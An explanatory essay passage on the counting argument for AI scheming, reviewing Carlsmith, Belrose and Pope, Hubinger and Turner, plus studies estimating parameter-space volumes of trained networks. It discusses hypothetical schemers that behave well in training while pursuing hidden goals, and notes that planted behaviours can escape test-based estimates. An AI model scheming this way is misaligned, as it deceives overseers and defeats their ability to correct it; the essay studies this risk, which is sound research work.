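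Even if scheming goals vastly outnumber other goals, the imbalance might not matter much. Carlsmith gives a hypothetical case with 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each training step can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome that imbalance, and a large training run has many more steps. The example doesn't show that those steps would remove schemers.

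Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy counting argument". There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think that training avoids it. The number of goals makes scheming more plausible here but doesn't set its probability. He calls this version "unprincipled and informal", and suspects that hearing so much discussion of scheming may have influenced him. He puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better than human-level model that pursues goals, understands its situation and was trained by standard methods on long, realistic tasks. That estimate also rests on arguments about the path training takes.

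In a footnote, he adds that the space of possible goals isn't well defined and seems to be infinite, so one needs a measure rather than a count. A measure assigns sizes to sets, as length and area do. The choice of measure can change the result even in simple cases. If a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, the probability that a cube's side is at most 1 cm is 1/2 under a uniform distribution over side lengths, but 1/8 under a uniform distribution over volumes.

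### A parallel argument about overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. A network overfits if it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. There are far more ways to overfit than to generalise, because only a narrow set of functions gives good answers on new examples, while an overfitting network can do almost anything on them.

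Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers, which allows 19,999^100,000,000 functions, or about 10^430,100,828. Training on 992 questions rules out every function that gets any of them wrong, but about 10^430,096,561 remain. Trained networks still generalise, even though the share of the remaining functions that would get even half of the new questions right is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate.

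Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data, so ordinary training could end at one, though it doesn't. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which researchers "poisoned" networks by also rewarding them for wrong answers on a separate set of examples. These networks still fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data.

The parallel with overfitting refutes the strict argument if that argument counts functions and treats them as equally likely. It is less damaging to the hazy version, whose conclusion is only that scheming deserves substantial weight in the absence of other evidence. Belrose and Pope think the hazy version fails too, because someone could have made the same argument for overfitting.

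### One network, several probabilities

Their diagnosis is that both arguments misuse the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability if there is no reason to favour any of them. The trouble is that the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. The small network from earlier,

f(x) = v1·relu(w1·x) + v2·relu(w2·x) + s·x,

shows this if each of its five parameters can only be −1, 0 or 1. There are then 3^5 = 243 settings, of which 66 fit the training points (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2). They compute five different functions, which agree on positive inputs and differ on negative ones:

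| Function for negative x | Output at −1 | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| x | −1 | 31 |
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 2x | −2 | 10 |
| −x | 1 | 4 |
| 3x | −3 | 1 |

The first row is the function y = x and the fourth is |x|. The probability that training returns the intended function depends on which possibilities count as equally likely:

| Equally likely possibilities | If y = x is intended | If \|x\| is intended |
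|---|---|---|
| Intended, unintended | 50% | 50% |
| The five functions | 20% | 20% |
| The 66 settings | 47% | 6% |
| The 14 settings that fit with s fixed at 0 | 14% | 14% |

The training data are the same in every row and don't favour any of these divisions. The third row would be right if someone actually drew settings at random until one fitted. The last row shows how much the network's design matters. With the direct connection s, 29 settings compute y = x with s = 1 and the hidden units contributing nothing. Without that connection, only two settings compute y = x.

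Belrose and Pope discuss the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to defend the principle by restricting it to the variables that explain the others. Counting goals would then be legitimate if a model had a distinct goal that explained its behaviour. Belrose and Pope reject this picture and regard goals as a way of summarising behaviour that comes from many habits, each triggered by particular circumstances. Carlsmith objects that explicit goals do explain some behaviour, such as when someone buys a flight to New York because they want to go there.

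Even if he is right, a model's weights explain both its goals and its behaviour. Huemer's restriction therefore seems to favour counting parameter settings rather than goals.

### Goals, functions or parameter settings

Evan Hubinger, whose earlier presentation of the argument Carlsmith cites, agrees that counting functions doesn't work. He says his own argument concerns parameterisations, the different ways of implementing a function, which the overfitting parallel leaves out. Suppose some data points lie on a line. Only one line passes through them and there are endless ways to memorise them, but a huge number of programs compute the line. A short program leaves more bits unused, and each unused bit doubles the number of versions because it can take either value. Simple functions can therefore have more implementations than complicated ones, which would explain why networks generalise.

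This answers the parallel but makes the original argument harder to establish. Suppose a schemer saves *a* bits because its goal can be almost anything, but needs *b* extra bits for the reasoning from that goal to good behaviour in training. Schemers then have 2^(a−b) times as many versions as non-schemers. If *a* is 5 and *b* is 3, there are four times as many schemers; if the numbers are reversed, there are a quarter as many. Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for a real network. *b* might be small for a model that already plans far ahead, since it could use its existing planning machinery to scheme.

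Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, doubts that anyone has made the argument about parameterisations. He points out that Hubinger accepts that we don't understand parameter space well enough to use such arguments effectively. A critic noted that Hubinger had spoken of "only one saint", meaning a model with the intended goal, even though symmetries alone let many parameter settings produce the same function. Hubinger replied that he was simplifying for a talk.

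Turner concludes that the existing counting arguments provide almost no evidence for scheming. A better argument would have to estimate how much of parameter space leads to scheming, which he considers much harder than counting functions. He says he isn't arguing that alignment is easy.

Carlsmith accepts that hazy reasoning would have given substantial weight to overfitting before anyone had tested it. He doesn't think this was unreasonable at the time, or that the later evidence settles the question of scheming. Similarly, learning that Bob went golfing in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses is little evidence of where he eats. To apply the evidence about overfitting to scheming, critics would need to name a property that training favours and schemers lack. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but schemers might be simple.

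Carlsmith, Hubinger and their critics all reject a uniform count of functions as a prediction of what training will produce. They also accept that direct evidence about what training favours would matter more than any count. They mainly disagree about what to believe until that evidence is available. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Rejecting the counting argument can't justify a figure that low, because it only removes a reason for expecting schemers. The figure has to rest on their separate claims about training, such as that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. They present these claims only briefly.

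The dispute has continued since the release of GPT-5 in 2025. In a later exchange under the essay, one participant argued that counting works for lottery tickets only because each has the same chance of winning. Almost every possible value for a coin's bias is wrong, but if the coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 throws, we can still be confident that the true value is near 0.6. The participant also cited *CoinRun*, where moving the coin in a few per cent of training levels largely corrected the agent's behaviour, although countless other rules would have fitted those levels.

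The other participant replied that some measure is always necessary, and that under any reasonable measure most solutions favoured by training would still not be what people want. The critic answered that this argument would also rule out language models that follow instructions in languages their instruction training didn't include. This is a good objection to the general claim, but a weaker one to the specific worry about schemers, because a schemer would also follow those instructions.

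### Estimating a volume

One can try to measure parts of parameter space instead of arguing about them. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate how much of parameter space around a trained network behaves almost as the network does. They compare behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two sets of predicted probabilities p and q is

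KL = Σ p·ln(p/q).

It is zero if the predictions are identical, and its unit is the nat. Changing a prediction from 50/50 to 57/43 gives a divergence of about 0.01 nats, the cutoff that they normally use. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a random direction in parameter space and move away from the trained weights in a straight line.
2. Find the distance r at which the average divergence from the original network, over a set of test inputs, reaches the cutoff.
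3. Repeat this for many directions.
4. With n parameters, raise each distance to the power n, take the average and multiply it by a known constant. In two dimensions this is π times the average of r², the usual formula for the area of a circle.

The power n makes step 4 unreliable in large networks. With 1,000 parameters, a direction in which the region extends 10% further contributes 1.1^1000 (about 10^41) times as much to the average. A random sample will almost certainly miss the directions in which the region extends furthest, and so give far too small a volume. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample more often from directions in which behaviour changes slowly, and correct the average for this choice. The result is still likely to be an underestimate, so they treat larger estimates as more accurate.

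They also replace ordinary volume with the chance that starting weights drawn at random, usually from a Gaussian distribution, would land in the region. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate this chance at about 1 in 10^360,000,000. They compare it to correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

The network may have many equivalent copies elsewhere in parameter space, which the straight lines don't reach. Counting the copies made by reordering units would barely change the estimate, since even six layers of 512 units have only about 10^6999 orderings. Regions that behave similarly for other reasons could change it more, but the estimate doesn't count them.

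### The cutoff and the test inputs

The cutoff and the test inputs together form a functional criterion of sameness, and the volume depends on both. For small changes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance. Dividing the cutoff by 10 therefore divides each distance by √10 and the volume by 10^(n/2), where n is the number of parameters. Scherlis and Belrose found approximately this pattern in Pythia 31M. That model has about 31 million parameters, so lowering the cutoff from 0.01 to 0.001 would raise the number of zeros in the result from 360 million to about 375 million.

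The test inputs for Pythia were 20 pieces of text totalling 10,926 tokens. Because the cutoff applies to the average difference, a network could differ by 10 nats on ten of those tokens and still be within the cutoff, with an average of about 0.009. A difference of 10 nats is equivalent to making the correct token about 22,000 times less likely. The region could therefore include a network with a planted behaviour that rarely appears in the test text, and any behaviour that never appears there has no effect on the estimate.

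Network C from earlier, which computes y = x, shows the same problem with a single weight, v2. In C, v2 is −1, and the output at x = −1 equals v2. Suppose the starting value of v2 comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the other weights are fixed. If the test includes x = −1 and allows an error of 0.1, v2 has about a 5% chance of landing in the region around C. If every test input is zero or more, v2 can take any value and the chance is 100%. The region then includes network A, which computes |x|.

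Scherlis and Belrose found this problem in a network that recognises handwritten digits. Some pixels were never used in the test images, so the weights attached to them could grow without limit and the ordinary volume was infinite. The Gaussian makes the result finite, but it doesn't show what the network would do if those pixels were used.

The regions around two similar networks can also overlap, so adding up their volumes would count some settings twice.

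### What volumes say about gradient descent

Random sampling would almost never produce the Pythia network, but this tiny probability doesn't mean that gradient descent, which did produce it, was unlikely to. Researchers connect random sampling to training with the volume hypothesis, one form of which says that gradient descent tends to find larger regions among those with low loss. Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest form, in which training samples in exact proportion to the starting distribution and the fit to the data, is probably false for real networks. They find it more reasonable that the total volume of each separate region determines how often training ends there.

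Their evidence is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't test it directly. They trained a normal image classifier and a poisoned one that generalised worse. The poisoned network ended in a smaller region, as expected, although its region had been larger for much of training. They could detect the difference even with training images on which the two networks behaved alike, but they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. They suggest measuring the set of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour, since this would correspond almost exactly to the probability that training produces that behaviour.

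Measuring the volume for one network also reveals little about how common its kind is. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that the volume hypothesis allows for large regions that gradient descent never finds, because many smaller regions can have more total volume than one large one. A million regions of volume 1 have a thousand times the total volume of one region of volume 1,000. Comparing one schemer with one non-schemer therefore wouldn't settle the counting argument, even if both volumes were exact.

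In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) estimate how many weight settings of small image classifiers give each combination of training and test accuracy. Each weight is either 1 or −1, so the number of settings is finite, but with at least 75,958 weights there are far too many to check them all. Their program flips a few weights at a time and records both accuracies. It increasingly avoids combinations it has already visited often, until it visits all of them about equally. They then estimate the number of settings with each combination from how strongly the program had to avoid it.

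The team found the most common test accuracy among settings that classify every training image correctly, which is the accuracy that randomly sampling those settings would almost always give. They compared this with the accuracy that gradient descent reached after training on 30, 300 or 600 images. Gradient descent's advantage generally shrank as the number of images grew. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed, since one that found random sampling clearly worse used at most 32 training examples, while one that supported the volume hypothesis used much more data.

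This is some evidence that counting parameter settings becomes a better guide to training as data increase, which supports Hubinger's choice of what to count. It doesn't show whether schemers or non-schemers have more settings. The networks were tiny and only classified images, and the result may not hold for networks with ordinary weights or for language models. Pakman and colleagues also point out that whether a network generalises well depends on which new inputs the test contains, not only on the training set. A schemer that behaved well on all those inputs would count as generalising well, so its settings would add to the volume of good solutions.
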